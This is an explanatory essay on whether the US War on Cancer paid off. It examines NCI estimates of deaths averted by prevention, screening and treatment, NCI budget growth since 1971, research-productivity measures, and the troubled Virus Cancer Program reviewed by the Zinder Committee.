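The most direct evidence on this dispute is a modeling study led by NCI researchers, *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020* (Goddard, Feuer and colleagues, 2024). It used established computer models that simulate successive generations of Americans to estimate how many more people would have died of five cancers if nothing had improved since 1975, or since 1990 for prostate cancer. The full method compares four scenarios: no advances, only prevention or screening, only new treatments, and all of these advances together.

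The models estimate that 2.71 million people would have died of breast cancer from 1975 to 2020 without advances. New treatments alone would have prevented 770,000 of those deaths, and adding mammography (breast X-rays) prevented another 260,000. The split depends on which is counted first, because catching a tumor early saves fewer lives once doctors can treat it late. Goddard and colleagues' method favors treatment because it credits treatment with all the deaths it would have prevented alone, and screening only with the additional ones.

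In the models, prevention and screening still accounted for 4.75 million of the 5.94 million deaths averted across the five cancers, or 80 percent.

| Cancer | Deaths with no advances | Deaths averted | Through prevention or screening | Through treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 9.20 million | 3.45 million | 98% | 2% |
| Breast | 2.71 million | 1.03 million | 25% | 75% |
| Colon and rectum | 3.45 million | 940,000 | 79% | 21% |
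| Prostate | 1.01 million | 360,000 | 56% | 44% |
| Cervix | 370,000 | 160,000 | 100% | Negligible |

In the National Cancer Institute's *In five cancer types, prevention and screening have been major contributors*, Katrina Goddard called it a surprise how much prevention and screening had contributed. Most of that contribution comes from lung cancer. Without it, the share falls from 80 percent to about 55 percent, so treatment has done nearly as much as screening for the other four cancers. Breast cancer accounts for most of treatment's contribution and is the clearest exception to Bailar's verdict. Its death rate began to fall only after 1989, too late for him and Smith to have seen.

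The lung cancer estimate also has an unusual baseline. The models compare what happened with what would have happened if people had gone on smoking as they did before 1964, when the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, warned against cigarettes. Some of the 3.4 million deaths averted through less smoking must therefore be those of people who had quit before the National Cancer Act existed, so the War on Cancer does not deserve credit for all of them. Research still contributed, since people quit partly because scientists had shown that cigarettes cause cancer.

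The figure for prostate screening is the least certain. Jemal and colleagues reported that a large American clinical trial found no reduction in prostate cancer deaths with PSA testing, while a European one did. They also reported that these deaths had fallen substantially in countries where few men took the test.

The five cancers account for about half of patients but only 42 percent of cancer deaths. Goddard and colleagues left out liver, pancreatic and ovarian cancer because the models for them were not mature enough, and they also left out rare cancers. The study therefore misses the diseases that treatment has changed most, such as childhood leukemia, Hodgkin lymphoma and testicular cancer, and the newer gains in melanoma and myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. It also misses many of the cancers against which nothing has worked well. The 80 percent figure is an estimate for five common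 cancers. Four have a widely used screening test, and the fifth has a single overwhelming cause. For all cancers together, treatment's share of the averted deaths could well be higher than 20 percent.

It has probably been growing, too. In the models, which end in 2020, lung cancer therapy has no effect on deaths before 2014, when it mostly relieved symptoms. Siegel and her colleagues cite an estimate that better survival among patients at the same stage of disease meant nearly 174,000 fewer deaths from 2010 to 2019. However, lung screening and vaccination against the virus that causes most cervical cancer had hardly begun to affect deaths by 2020.

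### Which cures have arrived

Nobody has found a single remedy for cancer, and no treatment in use comes close.

Doctors can now cure some cancers. Around nine in ten patients with childhood leukemia, Hodgkin lymphoma or testicular cancer now live at least five years, and deaths have fallen steeply enough to show that these survival figures reflect real progress. But the treatment can do lasting damage. In one study that Siegel and her colleagues describe, nearly one in six survivors of childhood cancer had a heart attack or other major cardiovascular event by age 50, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of their peers.

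Farber's hope of curing half of all patients is harder to judge. Five-year relative survival was already 49 percent for people diagnosed in the mid-1970s, so by that measure his hope was nearly met within about five years. But relative survival is more lenient than a simple count of living patients, and surviving five years does not always mean being cured. Most patients now survive that long, though lead time and overdiagnosis account for some of them. About two-thirds of patients whose cancer has already spread to distant organs still die of it within five years.

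The country has partly met the goal of fewer cancer deaths. Between 1971 and 2019, the death rate fell for 12 of the 15 cancers that killed the most people when the National Cancer Act was passed, and rose for pancreatic, brain and esophageal cancer. If the overall rate keeps falling at its recent pace of 1.5 percent a year, it will reach half its 1971 level, about 100 deaths per 100,000 people, around 2046, seventy years after the 1976 bicentennial.

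## How much did research effort grow, and did progress speed up with it?

The National Cancer Institute's budget grew about 3.5-fold, from $233 million in fiscal 1971 to $815 million in fiscal 1977. Consumer prices rose by half over the same period, so the budget's purchasing power grew only about 2.3-fold.

The table's appropriations up to 1977 come from Rettig, and the later ones come from the National Cancer Institute's *Comparison of the Professional Judgment Budget, President's Budget, and Enacted Appropriations*. The last two columns adjust them for inflation using the consumer price index.

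| Fiscal year | Appropriation | In 1971 dollars | Multiple of 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | $233 million | $233 million | 1.0 |
| 1972 | $379 million | $367 million | 1.6 |
| 1973 | $492 million | $449 million | 1.9 |
| 1974 | $527 million | $433 million | 1.9 |
| 1975 | $692 million | $521 million | 2.2 |
| 1976 | $762 million | $542 million | 2.3 |
| 1977 | $815 million | $545 million | 2.3 |
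| 1983 | $988 million | $402 million | 1.7 |
| 1998 | $2.55 billion | $633 million | 2.7 |
| 2004 | $4.77 billion | $1.02 billion | 4.4 |
| 2015 | $4.95 billion | $846 million | 3.6 |
| 2026 | $7.35 billion | About $900 million | 3.9 |

The budget began rising before the Act. In fiscal 1971, which ended six months before Nixon signed the law, it was already 29 percent higher than the year before. From fiscal 1970 to 1977, it nearly tripled in real terms.

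The growth was also uneven. In 1974 the budget rose 7 percent and prices rose 11 percent, so the institute could buy less than the year before. The revived program for bringing existing methods of diagnosis and treatment to local doctors grew from $5 million to $34 million, which took up most of that year's extra $35 million. Funding for everything else barely rose, even before adjusting for inflation.

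The budget's purchasing power fell after 1977. By 1983 it was a quarter lower, and it did not recover until 1992. The budget expanded a second time between 1998 and 2003, when Congress doubled funding for the whole NIH. The NCI's purchasing power peaked in 2004 and is now roughly a tenth lower. These figures probably overstate purchasing power in the later years, because scientists' pay and equipment prices have tended to rise faster than the prices of household goods. The NCI's budget also includes AIDS research, which received $257 million in 2025.

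For fiscal 2026, the White House asked for $4.53 billion for the NCI, a cut of 37 percent, but Congress provided $7.35 billion, slightly more than the year before. The White House has asked for almost exactly the same amount for 2027, and Congress has not yet settled that figure. The House passed a stopgap spending measure in September, according to ACS CAN (2026), the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last of its spending bills in November. The stopgap runs out on 11 December, according to The Cancer Letter's *ACS CAN urges lawmakers to increase NCI funding in next appropriations bill* (2026).

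### All the money since 1938

For a forecast based on effort, cumulative effort matters more than the yearly budget. Yearly figures published by the NIH add up to $2.3 billion from 1938, the NCI's first budget year, through 1971, and to $6.1 billion through 1977. In 1971 dollars, the total rose from about $2.9 billion to $5.8 billion. The country spent about as much on the NCI in the six years after 1971 as in the previous 34. At the 1971 rate of spending, the same doubling would have taken twelve years.

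Later doublings came more slowly. Cumulative spending reached 4 times its 1971 level around 1989 and 8 times around 2005, and at the present rate will reach 16 times around 2030. A level budget adds a smaller fraction to the total each year. Between 1938 and 2025 Congress gave the NCI $181.6 billion, which after inflation is 14 to 15 times what it had given by 1971.

The NCI's budget grew faster between 1956 and 1963 than during the War on Cancer, rising from $25 million to $156 million, a more than fivefold increase after inflation. It then stayed roughly flat in real terms until 1970, which helps explain Mary Lasker's impatience. The cures for childhood leukemia and Hodgkin lymphoma grew out of treatments older than the Act, so if funding helped produce them, the earlier expansion probably deserves at least as much credit as the later one.

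### Companies, charities and other countries

The NCI was the largest but not the only funder of American cancer research in the 1970s. Its planners proposed an NCI budget of $852 million for fiscal 1978 within a national effort of more than $1.2 billion, so they expected about 30 percent of the money to come from other funders.

That share has since grown, mainly because of the drug companies. Members of the American industry's trade group now spend roughly $100 billion a year on research into all diseases. A tenth of that would exceed the NCI's budget, and cancer's share must be much higher than a tenth, since it is the largest field of drug development. Charities add less. Foreign governments, universities and companies add a good deal, but no single data series covers all of them back to 1971.

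Counts of scientific papers can roughly fill the gap, because they include published work from all funders and countries. The number of papers on cancer rose 3.5-fold between 1975 and 2006, while the NCI's real budget nearly doubled. Total effort has therefore almost certainly grown faster than the NCI's budget, and the fourteenfold rise in the NCI's cumulative spending is more likely to understate the growth of cancer research than to overstate it.

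### Was it ever a true crash program?

Defenders of the War on Cancer sometimes answer that the country never really tried. The Panel of Consultants had wanted the NCI's budget to reach $800 million to $1 billion by fiscal 1976, and it got $762 million. (The NCI's own table shows $915 million for 1976, inside the panel's range, but that sum covers fifteen months, because the government was moving the start of its fiscal year from July to October.)

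The shortfall was small before adjusting for inflation. But the panel chose its numbers in 1970 and could not have foreseen the later inflation. In 1970 prices, the 1976 budget was worth about $520 million. If the panel was thinking in those prices, the budget was two-thirds of its lower figure and about half of its higher one.

The effort also looks small beside the projects that inspired it. NASA's budget grew roughly tenfold between 1960 and 1966, when it accounted for more than 4 percent of federal spending, compared with 0.2 percent for the NCI in 1977. When Senator Yarborough presented the panel's report in December 1970, he complained that the government spent 89 cents per person on cancer research and $125 on the war in Indochina, and that Americans spent nearly twice as much on chewing gum as the government did on cancer research. In 1970 prices, government spending on cancer research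 rose to about $2.40 per person by 1977 and has hardly changed since, at about $2.50 in 2026.

Congress came fairly close to giving the program what its backers requested. For fiscal 1972 through 1977 it authorized $4.37 billion and appropriated $3.67 billion, or 84 percent. The NCI's director also sends a yearly budget estimate straight to the president. The director requested $948 million for 1977 and got 86 percent of it. In 1984 Congress gave slightly more than the director requested. The gap is much wider now. The request for 2026 was $11.5 billion, and the NCI got 64 percent. A director may ask only for what seems politically possible, so these requests do not show what an all-out effort would have cost.

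The NCI also probably could not have used much more money well in the early 1970s. Its budget grew 62 percent in fiscal 1972 alone. In 1974 a committee led by the biologist Norman Zinder reviewed the NCI's largest contract program, a search for viruses that cause human cancer. The committee was "quite sure" that the same money would have achieved much more if the NCI had let many more laboratories compete for it. The officials who ran the program dominated the review of proposals, and the reviewers included scientists who held contracts or hoped to get them. Spending more money in the same way would have made these problems worse.

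Later spending allows a cruder test. By about 1993, the NCI had received $10 billion in post-1971 appropriations, measured in 1970 dollars, which was the amount Yarborough's experts had thought sufficient. The death rate had only just begun to fall. The money was spread over two decades instead of one, and a concentrated effort might have worked better, but anyone who argues this has to explain why the speed of spending mattered so much.

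Cancer research never got an Apollo-sized budget, but this objection does little to explain the missed forecast, because cumulative effort still doubled in half the time it would otherwise have taken. If progress depended only on cumulative effort, an increase of that size should have had some visible effect.

### Did progress keep pace with effort?

Looking for that effect requires a measure of research productivity, which means progress per unit of research effort. In the best-known attempt, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), the economists Bloom, Jones and two colleagues compared research effort with results in fields from computer chips to corn. They found that in almost every field it took more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. For medicine, they measured results in years of life saved.

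They start from a simple model of death. Suppose people face a constant yearly risk *c* of dying of cancer and a constant risk *o* of dying of anything else. Their remaining life expectancy is then 1/(*c* + *o*). If the cancer risk falls by a small percentage, the gain in life expectancy is the product of:

- the share of all deaths that cancer causes, *c*/(*c* + *o*)
- the remaining life expectancy, 1/(*c* + *o*)
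- the percentage by which the cancer risk fell

If cancer causes a quarter of deaths, people have an average of 20 years left to live, and the cancer risk falls 2 percent in a year, each person gains a tenth of a year on average. That is 100 years of life per 1,000 people, about what Bloom and his coauthors found at the peak.

Research effort here is the number of cancer papers in PubMed, the US government's database of medical literature. The broad count includes every paper that librarians tagged with the subject of cancer, and the narrower count includes only those that also have a clinical-trial tag. Productivity is the number of years of life saved divided by the number of papers.

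| Disease and period | Rise in papers | Fall in years saved per paper | Rise in clinical-trial papers | Fall in years saved per trial paper | Implied change in years saved annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold | 0.7-fold |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold | About 1.0-fold |

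Bloom and his coauthors stress the falling productivity, but the final column, calculated by dividing their numbers, is more hopeful for cancer as a whole. If papers rose 3.5-fold and the yield per paper fell by a factor of 1.2, then the yearly gain in life must have nearly tripled. On this measure, progress sped up between 1975 and 2006 by almost as much as the number of papers grew.

Progress peaked around 1990, when the yearly gain was more than 100 years of life per 1,000 people. The gain fell to about 60 in the 2000s, while the literature kept growing. Research productivity therefore rose until the mid-1980s and then declined. If the study had ended in 1985, its results would have been evidence that cancer research was getting easier.

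The medical figures come from the 2017 working paper. The version that Bloom, Jones and colleagues published in 2020 has the same overall conclusion, and its *Online Appendix* (2019) lists the same sources for the cancer measure. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of the published version, the economist Matt Clancy pointed to the same exception in its health charts, where a constant amount of research produced constant or even rising gains in some periods, mostly before 1990.

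### How far to trust those numbers

The weakest part of the calculation is the cancer risk. Bloom and his coauthors derived it from five-year survival among patients aged 50 and over, not from the death rate. They took the negative logarithm of the share who survive, so a rise in survival from 49 to 70 percent cuts the derived risk in half. Lead time and overdiagnosis can account for much of such a rise.

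The survival-based measure peaks around 1990, close to the wave of PSA testing for prostate cancer and almost exactly when the national cancer death rate was at its highest. After that, the death rate began to fall and then fell faster, while the survival-based measure declined. Progress after 1990 therefore sped up by one measure and slowed down by the other. Both measures are imperfect, since the death rate partly reflects smoking decades earlier and part of the hump in the economists' chart is probably an effect of screening.

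A measure based on patients who already have cancer also leaves out people who never got it, such as those who quit smoking in time. For heart disease, Bloom and his coauthors used the death rate among people aged 55 to 64 because much of the improvement came from fewer people falling ill. The rows for cancer and heart disease are therefore not comparable.

Counting papers by keyword can overstate the growth in research. Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2024), in *Counting Clinical Trials*, trained language models to pick out papers that report the results of a drug trial in people, and identified about 150,000 of them from 2010 to 2022. Keyword searches of the kind Bloom and his coauthors used showed a sharp rise in trials after 2010, but this more careful count was flat. The searches had also picked up papers that only discuss trials, such as reviews of earlier studies, and journals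 were publishing more of those every year.

Their data begin after the period of the cancer study, so they cannot show that the 14.1-fold rise from 1975 to 2006 is wrong. But if the same mistake was growing in those years, the rise is probably overstated, and so is the 4.8-fold fall in productivity. They also found that leading medical journals never cite about half of trial papers, so the number of papers is an uneven measure of effort in any period.

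To check for such errors, Clancy proposes calculating how far researchers would have had to shift towards goals that the measure ignores if productivity had never fallen. For corn yields, the share of research aimed at yield would have had to drop by 83 to 95 percent, which Clancy finds hard to believe. For cancer, the same check gives a drop of 79 percent for clinical trials but only 17 percent for all papers. The 17 percent drop is easy to believe, because scientists could have shifted that much of their work to easing side effects, for example, or to basic biology with no early benefit.

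The evidence that cancer research became much less productive therefore rests mostly on the trial count, the more doubtful of the two counts. The breast cancer result looks stronger because productivity fell steeply by either count, but it too depends on survival after diagnosis. It is also hard to reconcile with the models of Goddard and colleagues, in which treatment achieved most against breast cancer.

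A more basic problem is that the series cannot show whether progress sped up when funding rose under the National Cancer Act, because it has no data from before the increase. It begins in 1975, when the NCI's real budget was already more than twice its 1971 level.

### What would have happened without the Act?

Nobody can observe a history in which Congress left the NCI's budget alone, and the available substitutes are poor.

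Funding for heart disease research grew much less than funding for cancer research, but the death rate from heart disease has fallen further. The NIH's heart institute had a budget of $195 million in fiscal 1971, not far below the NCI's. By 1977 it had $397 million, an increase of about 36 percent after inflation, while the NCI's budget rose 134 percent after inflation. The age-adjusted death rate from heart disease has fallen by about two-thirds since 1970, more than twice the fall for cancer.

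This is fair evidence that rapid progress does not require a large budget increase, but weak evidence that the cancer money was wasted, because the two diseases differ in too many other ways. A smoker's risk of a heart attack drops within a few years of quitting, but the risk of lung cancer takes much longer to fall. Doctors could also give millions of people drugs for high blood pressure, and later for cholesterol, before they fell ill. Heart research also had support from Congress, which passed a similar law for heart, lung and blood diseases in 1972. Without its own Act, progress against cancer might have lagged even further behind.

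Other countries are no better as a control group, since their doctors read the same journals and prescribe the same drugs.

Comparing one cancer with another avoids some of these problems, because different cancers are treated in the same hospitals, under the same regulators and over the same period. The economist Frank Lichtenberg, cited by Bloom and colleagues, made this comparison for 1999 to 2013 and found a sizable link between the amount of research published on a cancer and later changes in deaths and years of life saved. This is some of the better evidence that research effort matters, though the link could partly run the other way if scientists move towards cancers where progress has already begun.

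Studies have estimated large returns from cancer research. In *An Economic Evaluation of the War on Cancer*, Darius Lakdawalla and colleagues (2010) estimated that better survival between 1988 and 2000 added 23 million years of life. Joseph Unger and colleagues (2023) took the benefit found in each successful trial run by the NCI's network of research groups and applied it to the American patients who could have received the treatment. They estimated that these treatments had added 14.2 million years of life by 2020, at a cost to the government of $326 per year of life gained.

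If that estimate is even roughly right, the trials were a bargain. But it compares patients who got the new treatment with patients who got the old one, which assumes that nobody else would ever have found out which was better. A drug company or a European group might have run a similar trial five years later, in which case the NCI's contribution was five years of earlier use. That is still worth a lot, but much less than the full total. The trial network also dates from the 1950s, so some of its successes would have come without the budget increase.

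The overall cancer death rate cannot show whether the extra research effort sped up progress. If the effort brought every advance forward by five years, the death rate in 2023 would have been about 5 percent higher without the Act, roughly where it actually was in 2018. But the death rate without the Act was never observed, so the two cannot be compared. A sudden improvement in the trend soon after 1971 would have suggested that the effort helped. There was none, but lung cancers caused by earlier smoking were pushing the rate up at the time, and new treatments take years to reach patients.

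Nobody has shown that the Act saved no time, and the trials and the comparison between cancers make it unlikely. The claim that doubling the effort halved the wait has even less support. The Act may have saved anywhere from a few months to many years, and the figure probably differs between cancers. Even a small saving of time would matter a great deal to patients. In Goddard and colleagues' models, new breast cancer treatments prevented an average of about 17,000 deaths a year from 1975 to 2020, with more in the later years, so getting all of those treatments one year sooner would have saved at least that many women.

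## Was the science of 1971 too immature for a crash program?

The most common explanation for why the extra money brought no cure by 1976 is that nobody yet understood cancer well enough to plan one. Arthur Upton, who directed the NCI from 1977 to 1979, gave this answer when people asked why the War on Cancer had not moved as fast as the Manhattan Project, which built the atom bomb, or the Apollo program. He repeated it in *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* (1991), a collection of statements by people who had run or promoted the cancer program. The bomb and the Moon landing, he wrote, were "essentially engineering efforts", because the science was already advanced enough for managers to plan and schedule the work in detail. Progress against cancer depended on further research, and nobody could predict what kind or how much.

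Those who think the science was too immature argue that a crash program can meet a deadline if the people running it already know the principles behind the problem and only have to build something that uses them. In their view, nobody in 1971 knew what turns a normal cell into a cancerous one, so no budget could have bought a cure by a particular date.

That conclusion is only about dates. Even if a cure depends on an unknown number of discoveries, more money brings it nearer as long as money speeds up discovery. The claim that money was nearly useless until the science matured is much stronger and needs its own evidence.

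### What nobody knew in 1971

Scientists already knew the structure of DNA, and they knew that tobacco smoke, radiation and certain chemicals could cause cancer. They also knew of more than 100 viruses that caused it in animals. But they didn't know what these causes did inside the cell. The table lists the main gaps and when researchers began to fill them.

| Open question in 1971 | What researchers found | Year |
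|---|---|---|
| Where do cancer-causing genes come from? | The gene that lets a chicken virus cause tumors is a copy of one in the bird's own normal cells | 1976 |
| Do human tumors contain damaged versions of such genes? | A single changed DNA letter had activated one in a bladder cancer | 1982 |
| Do cells have genes that hold tumors back? | Several teams closed in on a gene whose loss causes retinoblastoma, a childhood eye cancer, and isolated it | 1986 |
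| How does a common tumor develop? | Colon tumors collect a series of mutations as they grow more dangerous | 1988–90 |
| Which genes are altered in the common cancers? | Surveys covered most known genes in breast and colon tumors, and later 33 types of cancer | 2006–18 |

Oncogenes are genes that drive a cell towards cancer when they mutate or become overactive, and tumor suppressors are genes that normally restrain growth. Harvard Magazine's *What Causes Cancer* (2003) describes how J. Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus won the 1989 Nobel Prize for finding the normal cellular genes from which oncogenes arise. They published the discovery in 1976, the year by which Congress had resolved that cancer would be conquered.

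Treatments based on this kind of knowledge took even longer. Weber (2020), in *Cancer research*, dates the arrival of drugs aimed at specific molecules in tumors to between 1997 and 2000. If a cure had to wait for such drugs, the 1976 deadline was at least two decades too early.

The best-known version of the argument is a remark comparing an all-out effort against cancer to trying to land a man on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. People often credit the remark to Sol Spiegelman, a virologist at Columbia University, but the attribution is unconfirmed. It would have been awkward for him to say, since he held an $800,000 contract from the NCI's own crash program on cancer viruses.

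The comparison describes Apollo accurately. Casadevall and Fang (2016) point out in *Moonshot Science* that the Moon landings used seventeenth-century physics and rocketry from the German missile programs of the 1940s. Craig Thompson, then president of Memorial Sloan Kettering, said in the center's retrospective that NASA already had all the physics it needed when it planned the missions.

It is less fair to medicine, because doctors have often cured diseases they did not understand. They were curing some children with leukemia and some patients with Hodgkin lymphoma before anyone had identified an oncogene. Jonathan Rhoads, who chaired the National Cancer Advisory Board in the 1970s, wrote in 1991 that platinum-based drugs had "revolutionized" the treatment of testicular cancer. Those drugs came from an accidental observation about bacteria, and doctors did not need a theory of cancer to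 use them.

So a cure did not strictly require knowledge of the mechanism, but without that knowledge researchers had little idea where to look. The NCI's chemotherapy program had spent about $330 million since 1955 testing chemicals under the unwritten motto "Nothing too stupid to test", according to Nicholas Wade's *Special Virus Cancer Program* (1971), which the journal *Science* published the day after Nixon signed the Act. The program still missed many of the more useful drugs of the time. Spending more on such a search buys more tests, and so a better chance of finding something, but nobody can say how many tests it will take.

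### The search for a cancer virus

The NCI did run one part of its research like a moonshot. The Virus Cancer Program, as it was later named, began in 1964 as an attempt to find the viruses that cause human leukemia and make vaccines against them. It started with $10 million, largely because researchers had linked a newly discovered virus, Epstein–Barr, to Burkitt's lymphoma, a tumor found mostly in African children. By fiscal 1972 its budget was $49 million, about an eighth of the NCI's appropriation.

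Irish Health Pro's *Cancer research* puts the NCI's spending on cancer viruses at more than $6.5 billion over fifteen years, in 2017 dollars. That total probably includes work outside the program, since the program's 1972 budget, repeated for fifteen years, would come to a little over $4 billion.

The historian Robin Scheffler told the Cancer History Project that the model was the effort to develop a polio vaccine. The March of Dimes, a charity, had pushed hard for the vaccine and got it much sooner than most experts expected. That success also left many virologists looking for a new problem. Carl Baker, who directed the NCI when the Act passed, argued that cancer was too deadly to wait for scientists to agree that a human cancer virus existed. He wanted to prepare every stage at once, from discovering the virus to mass-producing the vaccine.

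In *Political Viruses*, Scheffler (2013) searched scientific journals, annual reports and congressional testimony for the discovery that had persuaded everyone of the virus theory of cancer, and found none. For every advocate of the theory there were several prominent skeptics. Scheffler compares the program to a moonshot "building a rocket for a planet people couldn't agree was even out there." But he also observes that its backers had some reason for hope, because in the late 1960s the field did seem to be on the verge of finding a human cancer virus.

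By Christmas 1971 the program appeared to have found three human cancer viruses. Scientists in Houston announced a candidate in July, and teams at the University of Southern California and Georgetown University announced two more in December. All three teams had NCI contracts. A rival group within the program soon concluded that the Houston virus was a mouse virus that had contaminated the cell culture. The California team had grown human cancer cells in cats, and its rivals called its discovery a cat virus. None of the three proved to be a human cancer virus.

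Wade found the program's managers absorbed in charts that divided vaccine development into five phases and three subphases, with boxes for each "decision point". The program's laboratory scientists thought the charts absurd but harmless. Virologists outside the program were harsher, though nearly all asked Wade not to print their names, and many said they feared losing NCI money.

People who knew the program well disagreed sharply about whether it had sped up research. Robert Huebner, one of the three scientists who controlled most of the contracts, said discoveries were coming 10 to 20 times faster than they otherwise would. Another thought ordinary grants could have produced everything the program's contracts had at a sixth to a tenth of the cost, but neither estimate was based on measurement.

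The best test of Huebner's claim is the work on reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that some tumor viruses use to copy their genes from RNA into DNA. Howard Temin and David Baltimore discovered it in 1970. Neither was on the program's payroll, though the program had supplied Baltimore with virus. After the discovery, the program gave researchers $4.5 million worth of virus to study the enzyme, and its officials claimed to have made ten years' progress in little more than one. A prominent scientist in the field, speaking to Wade, blamed the free virus for "all this terrible work", and several others thought grants would have produced slower but sounder results. The program probably sped up the follow-up work and somewhat lowered its quality, but it had not planned the discovery.

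### What the Zinder Committee found

Complaints like these led the National Cancer Advisory Board to order a review in March 1973. Nine scientists conducted it under Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University and reported a year later.

According to The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants*, Zinder's committee thought viruses probably caused some human cancers, and it had no objection to the amount the NCI spent on virology. It objected to the belief that researchers already knew enough to make a vaccine. In Rettig's summary, the committee thought scientists knew too little about how the disease worked for the comparison with polio to hold. The NCI's written reply, which the Cancer History Project reprints, restates the committee's charge that the program had assumed most of the basic information was on hand for a definitive result within a fairly short time,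 an assumption the committee considered destructive.

The members were just as critical of how the program spent its money. Most NIH research money went out as grants, which pay for a scientist's own idea after other scientists have judged it against competing proposals. The virus program used only contracts, which pay for work the government specifies. In one year it spent $42 million on 131 contracts, while the NCI spent $7 million on about 100 virology grants outside the program. The average contract was therefore more than four times as large as the average grant, although some contracts paid for viruses and other supplies instead of research.

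Until June 1973, contractors often sat on the committees that reviewed their own contracts. According to Wade's list of the members of Huebner's review panel, six of the seven from outside the NCI held contracts from the program, five of them from Huebner's own section. A member who voted against a contract had to justify the vote in writing, and abstentions counted with the majority.

Zinder and his colleagues wrote that the program's direct targets had "become fuzzy since 1964" even as its budget grew, and that it seemed to have become an end in itself. They blamed the almost automatic renewal of contracts for some of the poor research. They recommended ending every existing contract within three years and opening the money to competition. They wanted to keep the service that supplied laboratories with standard viruses and cells.

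The NCI replied that it had never thought the problem would be easy. It pointed out that the contracts employed 2,290 people, who had published 1,183 papers in fiscal 1972. Those figures show that the program was active, but nobody had disputed that. The NCI also set up a new pool of 60 reviewers and an outside advisory committee, and by June 1975 the board members monitoring the changes were broadly satisfied.

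The program is therefore not a clean test of whether the science was too immature, because the NCI could have corrected the conflicts of interest in 1964 without learning anything new about cancer. But the two problems were connected, since a bad contractor's failure is easier to see when the target is known. Nobody in this program could say what a successful year would look like, so it was easy to keep renewing contracts.

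### Were the virus hunters wrong?

They were partly right, since viruses do cause some human cancers. Hepatitis B can lead to liver cancer, human papillomavirus causes most cervical cancer, and doctors now accept Epstein–Barr as a cause of several cancers. In 1980 Robert Gallo's group at the NCI reported the first known human retrovirus, HTLV-1, which causes a rare leukemia. The program had put much of its money into retroviruses, the family of viruses that use reverse transcriptase.

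By then the field had lost credibility. According to *Reflections on Some of the Exceptional Features of HTLV-1 and HTLV-1 Research*, which Gallo co-wrote, the Journal of Virology immediately rejected the first major paper, and its editor more or less said that everyone knew there were no human retroviruses. The article traces part of this hostility to a leading New York laboratory that had claimed to detect such viruses in many human cancers. Other scientists could not confirm those claims. Unconfirmed claims from the well-funded years seem to have made the real discovery harder to publish, though Gallo had a personal stake in the story and other journals soon accepted his papers.

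Vaccines against two cancer-causing viruses, hepatitis B and papillomavirus, also arrived and now prevent cancer. Both are DNA viruses, a group that Wade had credited the program with helping largely to rule out as a cause of human cancer. The program was right about the adenoviruses, which are also DNA viruses.

The hepatitis B vaccine is also evidence against the view that understanding must come first. At a meeting that Upton called in 1978, Baltimore argued that scientists could not make a useful vaccine against liver cancer until they knew how the infection caused it. Baruch Blumberg, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering the hepatitis B virus, answered that scientists routinely made vaccines without knowing how the virus caused disease. Blumberg was right, and a vaccine was in use within a few years. By Scheffler's account, Baltimore ended the exchange by saying that preventing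 liver cancer in Africa would not fulfil their mandate to deal with cancer at home.

In 1971, researchers looking for cancer-causing viruses had no way to choose among plausible leads. A larger budget let them pursue more leads, but the program's managers directed much of the money to their own favorites. A program that spread its money more widely might have reached the hepatitis and papilloma viruses sooner, even without a better theory.

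### A plan in seven volumes

Baker began work on the national cancer plan before the Act required one, and Rettig says it was probably the largest planning effort in the history of biomedical research. The NCI hired a firm of systems analysts for $800,000 to help develop the plan.

NCI staff worked from the top down, starting with a single goal, to reduce the number of cancer cases and the illness and deaths they caused. They divided this goal into seven objectives, the objectives into 35 approaches, and the approaches into "approach elements". The forty panels of scientists then met for three days at a time to describe the projects each element would need. The result was one volume for each objective, followed by a digest, a strategic plan and, in August 1974, an operational plan.

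Even Benno Schmidt and Frank Rauscher, who ran the program, gave the plan only mild support as a management tool. In March 1974 the NCI was still advertising for an outside organization to classify the scientific content of its projects. Apollo's managers would probably not have needed such a classification, since they had started from the spacecraft and worked back to the parts.

A plan can direct research only if the planners know roughly what each step will produce. The NCI's planners could list goals such as "find the virus" or "understand how cells become cancerous", but they could not tell the next group of scientists what to do with the answer, so their plan was useful mainly as a catalogue of promising work.

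In a 1972 passage that Rettig quotes, the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas described the choice facing the country. Some people, he wrote, considered cancer an unsolved but approachable scientific puzzle, which good researchers would solve with enough money and time. Others thought understanding had gone about as far as it would for some time, and wanted to spend the money on giving existing treatments to more patients. Thomas did not claim to know which side would prevail.

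Neither side had grounds to expect a cure by the bicentennial in 1976. The puzzle-solvers needed an unknown amount of time, and the practical camp proposed wider use of surgery, radiation and existing drugs. Expecting a cure by then depended on a third view, which Thomas did not list, that research would produce new treatments on schedule.

### How the money paid for the missing biology

People who ran the program have a good reply to all this. If the biology was missing, they say, the Act paid for it.

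Vincent DeVita, who directed the NCI from 1980 to 1988, wrote in 1991 that the institute had at one point received about a quarter of the NIH's budget while supporting half of the country's research in molecular biology. Most of the money went into studying how cells grow, divide and become cancerous, rather than into the endless hit-or-miss drug trials that Rhoads recalled many people had feared. By 1991 Samuel Broder, DeVita's successor, was describing oncogenes and tumor suppressors as parts of an emerging "unified theory of cancer".

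Even the virus program contributed, though in a way nobody had planned. Bishop and Varmus made their discovery by studying a chicken virus that Peyton Rous had identified in 1911. Virologists looking for the viral gene that caused tumors found that it had come from normal chicken cells. The NCI's virus programs were set up to prove that viruses cause cancer. Scheffler and Natalie Aviles argue, in a paper summarized by the MIT STS Program, that these programs led directly to the theory that replaced that assumption, which is that damage to a cell's own genes can cause cancer without any virus. Scheffler thinks this would probably not have happened "for quite a while otherwise".

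Tumor viruses were also useful tools. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the Act accelerated research on animal viruses, including SV40, which the biochemist Paul Berg wanted to use to carry new genes into mammalian cells. Berg's work helped found genetic engineering, which much of modern drug development depends on.

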